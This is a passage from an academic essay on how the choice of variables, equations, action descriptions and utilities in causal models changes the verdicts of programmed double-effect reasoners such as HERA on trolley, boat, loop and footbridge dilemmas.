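Billy's throw now fails the safeguard. It makes a difference only if Suzy's rock doesn't hit, so we have to hold ST or SH at false. But BH was actually false, because Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle. If we return BH to false, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. Suzy's throw passes the safeguard. With BT held at false, the bottle shatters if she throws and survives if she doesn't, and returning BH to its actual value changes nothing.

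The two extra variables do not change the result of HERA's simpler test, under which neither throw caused the bottle to shatter. But they add a but-for effect of Suzy's throw, which is that her rock hits the bottle. This would matter in a program that assigned a utility to the hit instead of to the broken bottle.

### How far extra variables can change the answer

A designer can make a model support almost any causal claim by adding variables that change the story. If the model gives Billy's throw a second route to the shattering that bypasses Suzy's rock, his throw becomes a cause again. Halpern regards this as cheating and considers only conservative extensions. A larger model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if it keeps all the old variables and, however one sets all but one of them, the remaining one takes the same value in both models. The five-variable model of the bottle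 is a conservative extension of the three-variable one.

Even conservative extensions can change the answer more than once. In a story that Halpern takes from Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim survives. Three models of the story, each extending the one before, give these answers under the Halpern-Pearl definition:

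1. The model contains only the antidote and the survival. Since there is no poison, survival does not depend on the antidote, and the antidote is not a cause.
2. A new variable records whether the assassin adds poison. If one holds it at true, the victim survives only with the antidote. The antidote is now a cause of the survival, although nobody poisoned the coffee.
3. Another variable records whether the antidote neutralises any poison. This did not actually happen, and if the variable returns to false while there is poison in the coffee, the victim dies despite the antidote. The antidote is no longer a cause.

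Halpern proves that there is an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the last, in which the answer to "is A a cause of B?" keeps switching between no and yes. He finds this disconcerting but not a problem in practice. A child may first believe that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle and later learn that the rock has to hit it, and the child's causal judgements should change accordingly. Few further details are likely to matter, except in very abnormal circumstances.

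Halpern ranks possible situations by how normal they are and counts a dependence only if the situation that reveals it is at least as normal as the actual one. If it is also abnormal for any newly added variable to depart from the value its equation gives it, a single event that is not a cause in one model cannot become a cause in a conservative extension of that model. An event that is a cause can still stop being one. Halpern concedes that the assumption about new variables is "clearly quite a strong one". The result also covers only causes that consist of one event. Two events taken together can go from not being a cause to being one, but only once.

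Normality is an awkward fix for an ethical reasoner. Halpern asks whether people would judge the antidote differently in a world where poisoning was common or accepted practice. If they would, then what counts as a cause depends partly on what people accept, and the causal model contains a moral view before the program applies its moral rule. The designer must also choose how to rank situations by normality, which adds another free parameter.

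HERA avoids the endless alternation without any such ranking. Halpern shows that a conservative extension preserves every causal statement that mentions only the old variables, including statements about what would happen under an intervention. But-for claims are statements of this kind, so whether throwing a switch is a but-for cause of a death in a small model stays the same in every conservative extension. A designer who uses the but-for test still has to choose the original variables and decide which ones carry the utilities.

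### The overloaded boat

HERA's boat dilemma, in which the crew throws the biggest person overboard to save three others, depends on both of these choices. With a₁ for throwing him and a₂ for refraining, Lindner and colleagues use three consequence variables:

- c₁ := ¬a₁ (the boat sinks)
- c₂ := a₁ ∨ c₁ (the biggest person dies)
- c₃ := c₁ (the three others die)

The utilities are u(c₂) = −1, u(c₃) = −3, u(¬c₂) = 1 and u(¬c₃) = 3, and the crew intends a₁ and ¬c₃. The single variable c₂ covers the man's death by either route, so the throwing is not a but-for cause of it. HERA's proportionality sum counts only direct consequences, so it excludes his death and includes only the three rescues, for a total of 3.

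Lindner and colleagues cite the missing causal link to explain why the verdict does not violate the condition that forbids harm as a means. But that condition, as they define it, compares two consequences, and it holds here because the three others would still be saved if the man survived in the water. The missing link matters for proportionality, where it removes one death from the harms counted.

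When three lives can be saved, counting the death of the person thrown overboard would only lower the total utility from 3 to 2. A variant that Lindner and colleagues do not discuss has just one other passenger, so u(c₃) = −1 and u(¬c₃) = 1. Both people will drown unless the crew throws the bigger one overboard. With the single death variable, the sum is 1, and HERA permits the crew to do so.

A designer might instead use one variable for each manner of death: d₁ := a₁ (he dies because the crew throws him overboard) and d₂ := c₁ (he drowns when the boat sinks). The throwing is a but-for cause of d₁, which has utility −1, and of the other passenger's survival, which has utility 1. These sum to 0, so the verdict depends on the utility of ¬d₂, the fact that the man does not go down with the boat. If that utility is 0, the sum stays at 0 and HERA forbids the throwing, because it requires a sum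 greater than 0. If the utility is 1, the sum returns to 1 and HERA permits the throwing again.

The credit fits HERA's usual practice, since Lindner and colleagues give a positive utility to every death that does not happen. It also makes intuitive sense, because the man was going to die anyway and throwing him leaves him no worse off overall. But he doesn't survive, and it is odd to count it in the crew's favour that he drowned now instead of a little later. A designer could defend either position, though withholding the credit requires an exception to HERA's practice.

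A designer can reach the stricter verdict without that exception, by keeping the single death variable and changing the definition of a cause. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition one may hold c₁ at its actual value, so that the boat stays afloat. The man then dies if the crew throws him overboard and lives if it does not, which makes the throwing a cause of his death. Lindner and colleagues mention Halpern's more elaborate definitions but consider them irrelevant to their purposes. The difference would not change their published verdict, but it does change the verdict in the variant:

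| Encoding and definition of a cause | Sum with three others aboard | Sum with one other aboard | Verdict with one other aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death variable, but-for | 3 | 1 | Permissible |
| Two death variables, but-for, no credit for the avoided drowning | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 | Forbidden |
| Two death variables, but-for, credit of 1 | −1 + 1 + 3 = 3 | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | Permissible |
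| One death variable, Halpern-Pearl | −1 + 3 = 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 | Forbidden |

The other conditions of the doctrine hold in every row, so the verdict depends only on the sum. A designer can therefore get whichever verdict they expect in the variant, "permissible" or "forbidden", and could give a respectable reason for the encoding. The published dilemma is more robust, since its verdict under the doctrine is the same in all four rows.

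The published results for HERA's Pareto principle are less robust. One option cannot dominate another if it has a bad consequence that the other lacks. With a single death variable, throwing the man overboard dominates refraining, because he dies either way and throwing him saves the others. With two death variables, "he dies because the crew throws him overboard" is a bad consequence that refraining lacks. Throwing him overboard then no longer dominates, and the Pareto principle permits the crew to refrain, which it forbids in the published model. This happens even with three other passengers. HERA's utilitarian principle favours throwing him overboard in all these models.

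### Equations that agree until someone intervenes

Two equations can give the same outcome for every option and still lead to different verdicts. In HERA's model of the switch case, the equation for the deaths of the five is c₂ := ¬a₁, meaning that they die if the bystander does not throw the switch. A designer could also write c₂ := a₂, meaning that they die if the bystander refrains. Exactly one of the two actions is true in any option, so both equations always give the same outcome.

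The two equations give different results when HERA tests for causes. To find out what throwing the switch causes, HERA makes a₁ false without making a₂ true. This produces an odd situation in which the bystander neither throws the switch nor refrains from throwing it. Under the published equation, the five die in this situation, so throwing the switch is a but-for cause of their survival. Under the alternative equation, they live, so it is not. The death of the one person is then the only direct consequence with a utility, so the sum is −1 and the doctrine forbids throwing the switch.

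The alternative equation would also break HERA's requirement that an action causally influence everything the agent intends by it. The designer would therefore have to remove from the model the bystander's intention to save the five by throwing the switch, and the doctrine would then also forbid the action for lacking a good aim.

Lindner and colleagues have a reason for their equation that does not depend on this verdict. They want refraining never to cause harm directly, although it may let harm happen, and the alternative equation would make refraining a but-for cause of five deaths. They apply this convention to the whole suite, including the boat dilemma, where c₁ := a₂ would also reverse the published verdict. The convention is also a moral position, since many philosophers think that failing to prevent a death can cause it. A reader who looks only at the outcomes for each option would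 not notice that the equations contain this position.

### Intuitions about a few structures

A good theory of causation might eventually settle such questions for designers. Philosophers usually look for one by proposing a definition, testing it against their intuitions about a few small examples, and revising it. Clark Glymour and colleagues argued in 2010 that this method is unlikely to succeed, because the examples are a minute fraction of the possible ones.

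A Boolean variable that depends on n others has 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible equations, because an equation assigns true or false to each of the 2ⁿ combinations of their values. That makes 16 equations for two inputs, 256 for three and 4,294,967,296 for five. Many of the equations for five inputs differ only in the order of the inputs or in which value of a variable counts as "true", but more than half a million remain even if one treats these as the same.

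Halpern discusses an example with five inputs that Glymour and colleagues devised. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay at the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two voters agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first voter, the first voter's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote to stay, so all five go on the round-up.

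In a model with only the votes and the outcome, the Halpern-Pearl definition makes all five votes causes of the round-up, including the three against it. If the second voter had also voted to stay, the first voter would have stood alone against four, and the round-up would have won by the second rule. If the third voter had switched to the round-up in that situation, the majority would have decided to stay. The third voter's actual vote against the round-up therefore helps to bring it about in this imagined situation.

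Halpern responds by adding a variable for each of the three rules, showing whether the rule applies and which outcome it gives. Only the first two votes then count as causes, as most people would expect. But he also restates the voting procedure as two rules that give the same outcome as the original three for every combination of votes. If the added variables represent these two rules instead, all five votes are causes again, which Halpern thinks is not so unreasonable for a procedure that works that way. People's causal intuitions can therefore differ between two stories with the same equation for the outcome. If they do, a theory of causation has to get more cases right than there are equations.

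Pollsters can learn a lot about millions of voters from a thousand of them because they choose the thousand at random. Philosophers choose their examples of causation for being puzzling or easy to describe, so a definition that fits these examples may not fit the cases a robot meets. A reasoner that uses the definition may therefore misidentify causes in those cases.

### Rules for choosing a model

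Designers are not free to choose just any variables. Halpern refers to rules of thumb that he and Hitchcock proposed in 2010, though he considers them "certainly not definitive" and still thinks that building a good model is more of an art than a science. His own paper relies on several requirements that a critic can apply to a published encoding:

- The model should have a variable for every event that the story makes explicit. If the story says that Suzy's rock hit first, something in the model has to represent this.
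- It must make sense to intervene on each variable separately. A variable that is true by definition whenever two others are true does not qualify, because nobody could change it while leaving the other two alone.
- If an effect can come about in more than one way, the model should have variables for the different mechanisms.
- Variables that add detail should preserve the relations between the old ones.

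These requirements rule out the extra route from Billy's throw to the broken bottle and favour the five-variable model over the three-variable one. They also give some support to Lindner and colleagues' single death variable. If each manner of death has its own variable, an intervention can make both true, which would require the man to die twice. A designer can avoid this by keeping the single death variable and adding two variables for the mechanisms, one for the fall into the sea and one for the sinking. The doctrine's verdict remains the same as long as the utilities are still assigned to the death, because the new variables cannot change the but-for relation between the throwing and the death.

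Several choices still remain open. Halpern points out that one can also represent the order of the two rocks with variables for whether the bottle has shattered by a certain time, and that Suzy's throw is still a cause and Billy's still isn't. The choice between these models therefore doesn't affect which throw counts as a cause of the bottle's shattering. In the boat variant, the same technique introduces a new consequence. The throwing is a but-for cause of the man's being dead before the boat would have sunk, though not of his dying. If the designer gives this earlier death a utility of −1, the sum is zero and HERA forbids the throwing. If the man loses only a few minutes of life, a utility much closer to zero seems more reasonable, and the sum stays positive. None of the four requirements settles how bad the earlier death is.

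Philosophers also disagree about how much well-chosen variables can achieve. Halpern reports that Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue that a theory of causation does not need normality. In the antidote case, one of their examples, a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison gives the right answer without a ranking of situations. Halpern disagrees. He finds normality useful in some voting cases and for grading causes as better or worse, and nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace it. If Blanchard and Schaffer are right, designers have one fewer free parameter, but more depends on which variables they choose.

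Sometimes the variables come from a source that the modeller does not control. Halpern mentions work by Ilan Beer and colleagues, who use causal models to explain software errors and take their variables from the program's specification. A designer of ethical reasoners could similarly use only the variables with which a robot already represents its surroundings. The familiar dilemmas are described in a few sentences of English and have no such specification.

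*A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning* (Rothfus, 2025) offers a more systematic way to compare moral theories. It represents trolley problems as structural causal models with some additions. Consequentialist theories and theories inspired by double effect then share a single decision rule and differ only in the inputs they give it. If designers adopted a common framework like this, readers could run several theories on the same model and see exactly where the theories diverge. Two designers could still model the same boat case differently, so they would also need to agree on the variables and equations before comparing the verdicts.

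## Describing the action and deciding what counts as a means

Designers who agree on every variable and equation must still decide how to describe the agent's action and which events along the way are bad. Both decisions matter under the doctrine of double effect, which requires that the act not be wrong in itself and that no bad effect be a means to the good one. Philosophers disagreed about both long before anyone programmed the doctrine, so designers have considerable discretion.

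### One movement, many descriptions

A bystander who throws the switch moves an arm, turns a trolley, saves five people and kills one. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson treat these as one action described in four ways. Bennett writes in *Morality and Consequences* that, on their view, if someone does one thing by doing another, the two are the same action. The bystander kills the man by throwing the switch, so on this view the killing and the throwing are the same action.

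An agent can intend an action under one description but not under another, even when both descriptions are true of it. Bennett gives the example of a man whose act of pulling a trigger was also the act of killing his wife, although he intended only to pull the trigger.

HERA's first condition requires a single utility for the action, and the right number depends on how the action is described. Zero seems right for "moves an arm", and a negative number for "kills a man". If the designer uses "kills a man" in both the switch and footbridge cases, both actions fail the first condition. If the designer writes "throws a switch" in one case and "pushes a man to his death" in the other, the first condition alone separates them, and the program never has to distinguish means from side effects.

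Berreby and colleagues avoid this shortcut by describing the act in the footbridge case simply as pushing. The act then passes the first condition, and the rest of their program has to detect the fault. This description made the expected verdict harder to reach, which is evidence that they did not choose it to produce that verdict.

In Lindner and colleagues' main model of the lying case, the false belief is a harmful means. They also mention a model that gives the lie itself a utility of −1, so that it fails the first condition. Both models forbid the lie, but only because each counts either the lie or the false belief as bad. If a designer described the action as "utters a sentence" and gave the false belief a utility of zero, HERA would permit the lie.

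A designer could describe every action as a bodily movement with a utility of zero. This removes one free parameter, but it also makes the first condition useless, because every action would pass it. The verdict would then depend entirely on which consequences are bad and which of those are means.

### Closeness

In the footbridge case, the means of saving the five could be the stranger's death, or just his body stopping the trolley. If he somehow survived the collision, the five would be just as safe. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the death is not strictly needed but seems too close to what is needed for the agent to claim it was unintended.

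Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, discusses a surgeon who can save a woman in labour only by crushing the skull of the unborn child. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected that the child's death is not strictly a means of saving her, so the doctrine should treat it as a side effect. Foot replies that this reading would make nonsense of the doctrine. She imagines explorers in a flooding cave whose only exit is blocked by a fat man. They blow him up with dynamite and say they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thinks supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would have trouble saying where to draw the line. She then sets the difficulty aside and keeps to cases that are clear on any reasonable definition. A designer who wants to encode the footbridge case has to decide where to draw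 the line.

Bennett finds the appeal to closeness worse than vague, because nobody has explained what "too close" means or why it should matter morally. He proposes a test instead. A terror bomber kills civilians in order to lower enemy morale, while a tactical bomber destroys a factory and knows that the raid will kill just as many civilians. Would each have gone ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die? The answer depends on which of his other beliefs change too:

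- If no others change, both go ahead. The terror bomber still believes that morale will fall, and the tactical bomber that the factory will be destroyed.
- If every belief about causes and effects adjusts, both call off the raid. The tactical bomber infers that a raid which kills nobody must have missed the factory.
- If only beliefs about the effects of the deaths adjust, the terror bomber calls off the raid and the tactical bomber does not.

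Only the last version separates the two men. HERA's interventions follow the same pattern, since they leave the causes of the chosen variable unchanged.

However, the test has the awkward result that the terror bomber does not intend the civilians' deaths. Bennett first applies it to a politician who breaks up a trade union so that it cannot call a strike in December. The politician knows that the union will never recover, but intends only for it to be in disorder that month. In the same way, the terror bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" only until the war ends, so that people believe they are dead. He knows that they will stay dead, but this contributes nothing to his plan.

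Bennett considers a partial solution, which he credits to Gilbert Harman. An agent who never distinguishes the temporary condition from the permanent one should not count as intending only the temporary one. Bennett replies that just thinking of the distinction, perhaps because somebody asks about it, is enough to separate the two. In a formal model, the designer separates them for the agent by giving each condition its own variable.

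McMahan (1994) worries in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if intended means are this narrow. Delaney's *Two Cheers for “Closeness”* describes the same concern, that what looks like an intended bad effect turns out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one. Delaney partly defends closeness by appealing to the ordinary concept of intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, no clear resolution has emerged, so a designer can find serious philosophical support for either side.

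### Four patterns of verdicts from one graph

In HERA, this disagreement comes down to the utility of a single variable. One graph can represent both the switch and the footbridge case. The action a₁ brings about an intermediate event m, which kills one man (d) and keeps the five from dying (f):

- m := a₁
- d := m
- f := ¬m

The variable m means "the trolley hits the man" in the footbridge case and "the trolley is on the one man's track" in the switch case. The other assumptions are the same in both cases. The act has a utility of 0, the man's death has a utility of −1, and the survival of the five has a utility of 5. The agent intends the act and the survival of the five. For the switch case, this is HERA's published model with one extra step, which doesn't change any relation between the original variables.

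If the agent acts, m and d are true and f is false. With negated variables counted as consequences, HERA's conditions give the following results:

1. The act is good or indifferent, since u(a₁) = 0.
2. The agent intends nothing negative.
3. The agent intends something positive, the survival of the five.
4. The death is not a means to the rescue, because f stays false when an intervention makes d false. But m is a but-for cause of the rescue, because f becomes true when an intervention makes m false. The condition therefore holds if u(m) = 0 and fails if u(m) = −1.
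5. The act is a but-for cause of m, d and ¬f, whose utilities sum to u(m) − 1 + 5. This is 4 or 3, which is enough either way.

Only u(m) makes a difference. If it is 0, HERA permits the act. If it is −1, m is a harmful means and HERA forbids the act. Choosing the value separately for each case gives all four patterns:

| u(m) in the switch case | u(m) in the footbridge case | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
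|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Permissible | Permissible |
| 0 | −1 | Permissible | Forbidden |
| −1 | 0 | Forbidden | Permissible |
| −1 | −1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

These encodings therefore shatter the pair without any change to the rule, the graph or the value of a life. The second row contains the verdicts most people expect. Adding m to the agent's intentions would not change any row, since a negative m would then fail the second condition as well as the fourth.

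The man's death is never the means in this graph, even when the agent pushes him off the bridge. HERA's but-for test gives this result, which matches Bennett's view, so the program can forbid the push only if something other than the death is bad. The 2017 paper by Lindner and colleagues has no footbridge model, so they did not have to choose a value for m.

### Whether being hit is itself a harm

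A designer can defend the second row without mentioning the verdicts. A trolley that hits a man harms him even if he survives, because it breaks his bones. A trolley on his track only puts him in danger, and he may walk away unhurt if it stops short of him. On this view, the values of −1 in the footbridge case and 0 in the switch case reflect a real difference between the two events.

This is a good argument, but it commits the designer to treating collisions as harms and dangers as neutral in every case. The man on the side track is hit too, so the model of the switch case also needs a variable for the collision. Let e mean that the man and the trolley are on a collision course, and h that the trolley hits him. Both cases then have the equations e := a₁, h := e and d := h, but the last equation is f := ¬e for the switch case and f := ¬h for the footbridge case. The collision on the side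 track comes too late to help anyone, so it is not a means to the rescue, whereas the collision on the main track stops the trolley.

| Events that count as harms in every case | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Neither danger nor collision | Permissible | Permissible |
| Collision only | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Danger, with or without collision | Forbidden | Forbidden |

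With these conventions, the designer can no longer forbid the switch and permit the push, so the encodings do not shatter the pair. The usual verdicts follow from a convention that has some independent support. Matching them this way is better evidence than matching them by choosing u(m) case by case, though a designer who expects different verdicts can still choose either of two other conventions.

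The convention also changes the published verdict in the boat case, which held under every way of counting the man's death. Lindner and colleagues have no consequence variable for the man being thrown into the sea. Suppose a designer adds o := a₁, meaning "the man is thrown off the boat", and changes the equation for the sinking to c₁ := ¬o. If being hit by a trolley is a harm apart from death, being thrown into the open sea presumably is too. With u(o) = −1, throwing him off is a harmful means of saving the other three, so HERA forbids it. The sum of the utilities is still positive (−1 + 3 = 2), so only the fourth condition fails.

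The verdict depends on whether the variable stands for "he is off the boat" or "he is in the water", although both describe the same moment. A defender of the published verdict could choose the second, because the man ends up in the sea whatever the crew does. The variable would then be w := a₁ ∨ c₁, with the original equation c₁ := ¬a₁ for the sinking. Making w false does not sink the boat in this model, so his being in the water is not a means, and HERA again permits throwing him overboard. But the model leaves out the step that keeps the boat afloat, which is that he is no longer in it.

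Designers may not notice that the expected verdict influences such choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe on the "side effect effect", in which people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. Suppose an agent turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track with one workman. Some people would say that this agent intended the workman's death, but that a bystander who turns the trolley to save five merely foresees it, even though the causal structure is the same in both stories. If moral disapproval makes an effect look like a means, a designer who already thinks the push is wrong will tend to find the harmful description natural, and may believe that it comes from the story alone.

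### Involving the victim

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to keep the doctrine without relying on closeness. He objects to choices in which the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will harm them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. Such choices treat the victim as available for the agent's purposes. The objection covers both the terror bomber and the person who pushes the stranger, because both need to do something to their victims, even if neither strictly needs them to die.

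A program could mark the variables that involve a person and reject an action whenever one of them causes both the good result and a harm to that person. In the footbridge case, this would make u(m) irrelevant, because "the trolley hits the man" would qualify even with a utility of zero. In the switch case, the designer would have to decide whether "the trolley is on the one man's track" involves the man. Quinn's wording, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, suggests that it does not. The agent must further the purpose "precisely by way of" the victim's involvement, and the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

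Quinn's repair has critics, including McMahan. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp also discuss the problem of closeness in *Quinn on Double Effect*, which begins with a saying from the Talmud that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death. Quinn's idea still suggests a useful question for a program, which is whether the good result would have come about without the victim.

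### Removing the people involved

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a test that, as they describe it in prose, removes the entities involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still occurs. "The man is hit" and "the man dies" involve the same man, so the test gives the same result for both. It avoids the problem of closeness because it removes people instead of events.

The printed formula does something else. Γ is the set of formulae that describe the situation, and ⊙(f) is the set of names that occur in an effect f. The expression ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) stands for the formulae in Γ that contain none of those names, which is already the situation with the entities removed. To match the prose, the test should check whether the good effect g fails to hold given ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)). But the definition says:

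Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)

The subtraction leaves only the formulae that mention the entities. In the footbridge case, it would keep the formulae about the stranger and discard the starting positions of the trolley and the two people on the track. The program then probably could not derive that those two die, so the push would not count as using harm as a means. The push is forbidden in the published result, so the program presumably follows the prose rather than the formula. Deleting "Γ −" repairs the formula.

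The repaired test still depends on how the designer writes the formulae. In the published encoding, the switching action takes the trolley and two tracks as arguments, while the pushing action takes the person who is pushed. Removing every formula that names the man on the side track, P₃, therefore leaves the switching action in place, and the people on the main track survive. If the designer instead described the same movement by the bystander as "send the trolley at P₃", removing those formulae would remove the action too. The trolley would then kill the people on the main track, and the test would classify P₃'s death as a means.

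The result can depend on whether facts are joined by "and" in one formula or written as separate formulae. Suppose a single formula for the footbridge case gives the positions of all three people. Removing it because it names the stranger also removes the positions of the other two, so the program can no longer derive their deaths, and the push no longer counts as a means. Splitting the formula into three restores the published verdict, although both versions contain the same information. Requiring designers to split such formulae would solve this particular problem.

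Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede a different flaw. One example is breaking a window by hitting it with a bat. If we remove the bat and the window, no window breaks, so the hitting counts as a means of breaking it. This is the right answer, but the reason is unconvincing because there is no window left to break. They say that the definition still works in such cases, but stops being intuitive when the two events share an object.

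A more serious problem arises when the person who suffers the harm also does something useful. Suppose a dispatcher can save five patients only by sending an ambulance driver along an icy road, and knows the driver will hit her head. The driver still brings all five to hospital, and her injury does nothing to save them. But without the driver nobody reaches the hospital, so the test counts her injury as a means, and the program forbids the dispatcher to send her. HERA would permit it, because the injury and the rescue can have the same equations as the two consequences in its published switch model, and setting the injury to false leaves the five alive.

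Requiring the harm to come before the good effect does not help. If the driver slips in the hospital car park after the rescue, the patients are still alive afterwards, and they would not be if she had never existed. The problem also arises when rescuers act on their own initiative. Removing a rescuer who gets hurt also removes the rescue, so the program forbids people to save others when they would be injured doing so. Traditional defenders of the doctrine do not want this result, since one of their standard examples of a permissible act is a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to shield his comrades.

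The obvious correction, removing the injury but leaving the driver, gives the right answer for the ambulance. But the test is then about events again, and in the footbridge case the designer must choose between removing the death and removing the collision, which is the problem of closeness. Testing for the person avoids that problem but condemns too many rescues. The switch and footbridge cases do not reveal this trade-off, because the one person in each has no other part in the rescue.

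### The loop case and triple effect

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that the bystander may turn the trolley in the loop case, where only the collision with the one person keeps it from coming round to the five. She asked what difference an extra bit of track could make. In a HERA model, the extra track changes one equation to f := ¬e ∨ ¬h, which means that the five die if the trolley stays on the main track or if it does not hit the person on the loop. The collision becomes a but-for cause of the rescue, as in the footbridge case. The loop case therefore gets the same verdict as that case under each of the conventions about danger and collision.

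Someone who wants to permit the loop and forbid the push needs another distinction. Quinn's version of the doctrine doesn't provide one, since both cases use a person to stop the trolley. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, points out that for Quinn, using a person this way may only require a greater benefit to justify it. But in both cases one person dies and five are saved, so a higher threshold would either permit both or forbid both.

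Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect separates doing something *because* it will have an effect from doing it *in order to* bring the effect about. Liao recounts Kamm's introductory example, in which some people want to throw a party for fun but would not do so if they had to clean up alone. They expect their friends to feel indebted and help, so they go ahead. They throw the party because their friends will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. According to Kamm, the bystander in the loop case likewise turns the trolley because it will hit the one person, but not in order to hit that person.

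This requires a particular account of the bystander's aim. Kamm holds that the original problem is the trolley coming at the five from the front. Turning it solves this problem but creates a new one, because the trolley would then come at them from behind. Hitting the person on the loop happens to remove the new problem. In Kamm's terms, the collision defeats what would have defeated the bystander's reason for turning the trolley, but the bystander does not aim to cause the collision.

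Kamm argues that the bystander does not intend the collision, using conditions for intention that she takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone who intends a result looks for ways to achieve it, would try another way if the first one failed, and avoids intentions that conflict with it. The bystander need not look for ways to hit the person. If the trolley were going to jump over the person on the loop, the bystander need not be willing to give it an extra push to make it hit them. The bystander could also turn the trolley and then try to pull the person off the track.

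The same graph can represent Kamm's reasoning. Let p mean that the trolley hits the five from the front and q that it hits them from behind:

- p := ¬a₁
- h := a₁
- q := a₁ ∧ ¬h
- d := h

The collision with the one person (h) and the death (d) each have a utility of −1, keeping the trolley from hitting the five from the front (¬p) has a utility of 5, and the agent intends a₁ and ¬p. The collision is not a but-for cause of ¬p, because the trolley has left the main track whether or not it hits anybody. HERA therefore finds no harmful means. The utilities sum to 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, and HERA permits the bystander to turn the trolley. The push remains forbidden, because in the footbridge case the collision keeps the trolley from hitting the five from the front.

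The permission depends on assigning no utility to ¬q, the fact that the trolley does not hit the five from behind. If ¬q also has a utility of 5, as is usual in HERA, the collision with the one person is a harmful means to it, and HERA forbids turning the trolley. A designer can match the expected verdicts on all three trolley cases only by describing the rescue in two parts and counting only one of them as a good.

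Liao objects to this step in Kamm's argument because the bystander has the same reason to keep the trolley from hitting the five from behind as from the front, since either collision would kill them. The bystander's aim is most naturally described as simply keeping the trolley from hitting them. Kamm answers a related objection, that a single trolley cannot pose two different threats, by comparing the loop with another case that she considers morally equivalent. The philosopher Pruss, discussing triple effect on his blog, also doubts that it is worth saving people from a collision at the front if something will hit them from another direction.

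Liao also argues that Kamm's conditions for intention are too strict. Suppose you are at a party and your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts, not knowing that it includes a kind he is deathly allergic to. You see your chance to kill him and pass the tray. You had not planned to kill him or looked for ways to do it, and you would not try again if he declined the nuts, but you still intend to kill him. Likewise, a bystander could intend to hit the person on the loop without being willing to give an extra push.

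Even if Kamm's distinction applies to the loop case, it may not matter morally. Liao imagines inviting a rich friend to an expensive restaurant for the pleasure of his company, while counting on him to insist on paying. The plan takes advantage of the friend even though his money is not the purpose of the dinner. The bystander who counts on a person's body to stop the trolley likewise seems to take advantage of that person, whatever the bystander's primary aim.

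Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their formalisation subsumes triple effect through its clause on means, but that clause forbids bad effects that serve as means, a prohibition that triple effect relaxes. They do not simulate the loop case, but their program would forbid the switch there, because when their test removes the person on the loop, the trolley comes round and kills the others. Dropping the clause would permit the switch in the loop case but also the push on the footbridge, since no other clause separates the push from the ordinary switch in their simulations. A program for triple effect would need a theory of intention under which the agent intends the collision on the footbridge but not on the loop.

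The argument for calling triple effect a discovery is that the distinction does not come only from trolley cases. People also draw it when they talk about parties, and it has consequences that Kamm could have disliked, such as forbidding the extra push. Pruss uses it in theology, where God lets Adam and Eve act freely, although they may sin, because great goods will come of it. He can accept this use while rejecting Kamm's because he thinks free will is worth having even if no further good follows. His reasoning suggests that a designer could require in every case that the primary aim be worth achieving by itself, which is true of having fun at a party but not of protecting people from a trolley only from the front.

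One can argue that Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is a clause added to fit one example, because she offers it as a modification of double effect that can accommodate the loop case. Critics have criticized her method as well as her conclusion. Norcross (2008) gives a mock proof that Kamm has constructed infinitely many trolley cases, since for every case she has also devised a more intricate one. Otsuka (2008) gave *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* the subtitle "Squaring the Circle in Looping Cases".

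Both sides are partly right. The party example gives some reason to distinguish acting because of an effect from acting in order to produce it, but no reason to split the rescue of the five into protection from the front and protection from behind. Without that split, the distinction does not permit the bystander to turn the trolley. In a program, the ad hoc element would therefore be in the encoding of the loop case, even if the new clause in the rule were sound.

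The expected verdict is also less secure now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson argued in 2008 that a bystander should not turn the trolley even in the ordinary switch case, contradicting her earlier papers. If she is right, and the extra bit of track in the loop case makes no difference, the bystander should not turn the trolley there either. A designer who had added triple effect to reproduce Thomson's original judgement would then have fitted the program to a mistaken verdict.

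## Setting utilities, thresholds and intentions

The designer of a double-effect reasoner must choose and describe the events, then decide how good or bad each one is, how far the good must exceed the harm, and what the agent intends. If consequentialist and double-effect theories differ only in their inputs, as Rothfus proposes, a designer who can set the inputs freely can also choose much of the moral theory.

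### The value of not dying

HERA's switch model assigns the deaths of the five a utility of −5 and the absence of those deaths a utility of 5. Lindner and colleagues call the absence "the lucky case" and assume it is positive. A designer could instead score it 0, because the five gain nothing they did not have before the trolley got loose. The bystander then no longer intends any positive consequence, so HERA's third condition fails. The fifth fails too, because the utilities of the direct consequences now sum to −1 + 0 = −1. HERA therefore forbids throwing the switch.

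If every survival scores 0, throwing the switch yields −1 and refraining yields −5, so HERA's utilitarian principle still favours throwing it. This principle compares the options, so adding the same number to the utilities of an event and its absence doesn't change which option it favours. HERA's version of the doctrine of double effect depends on whether each utility is above or below zero, so the designer's choice of zero point can change its result.

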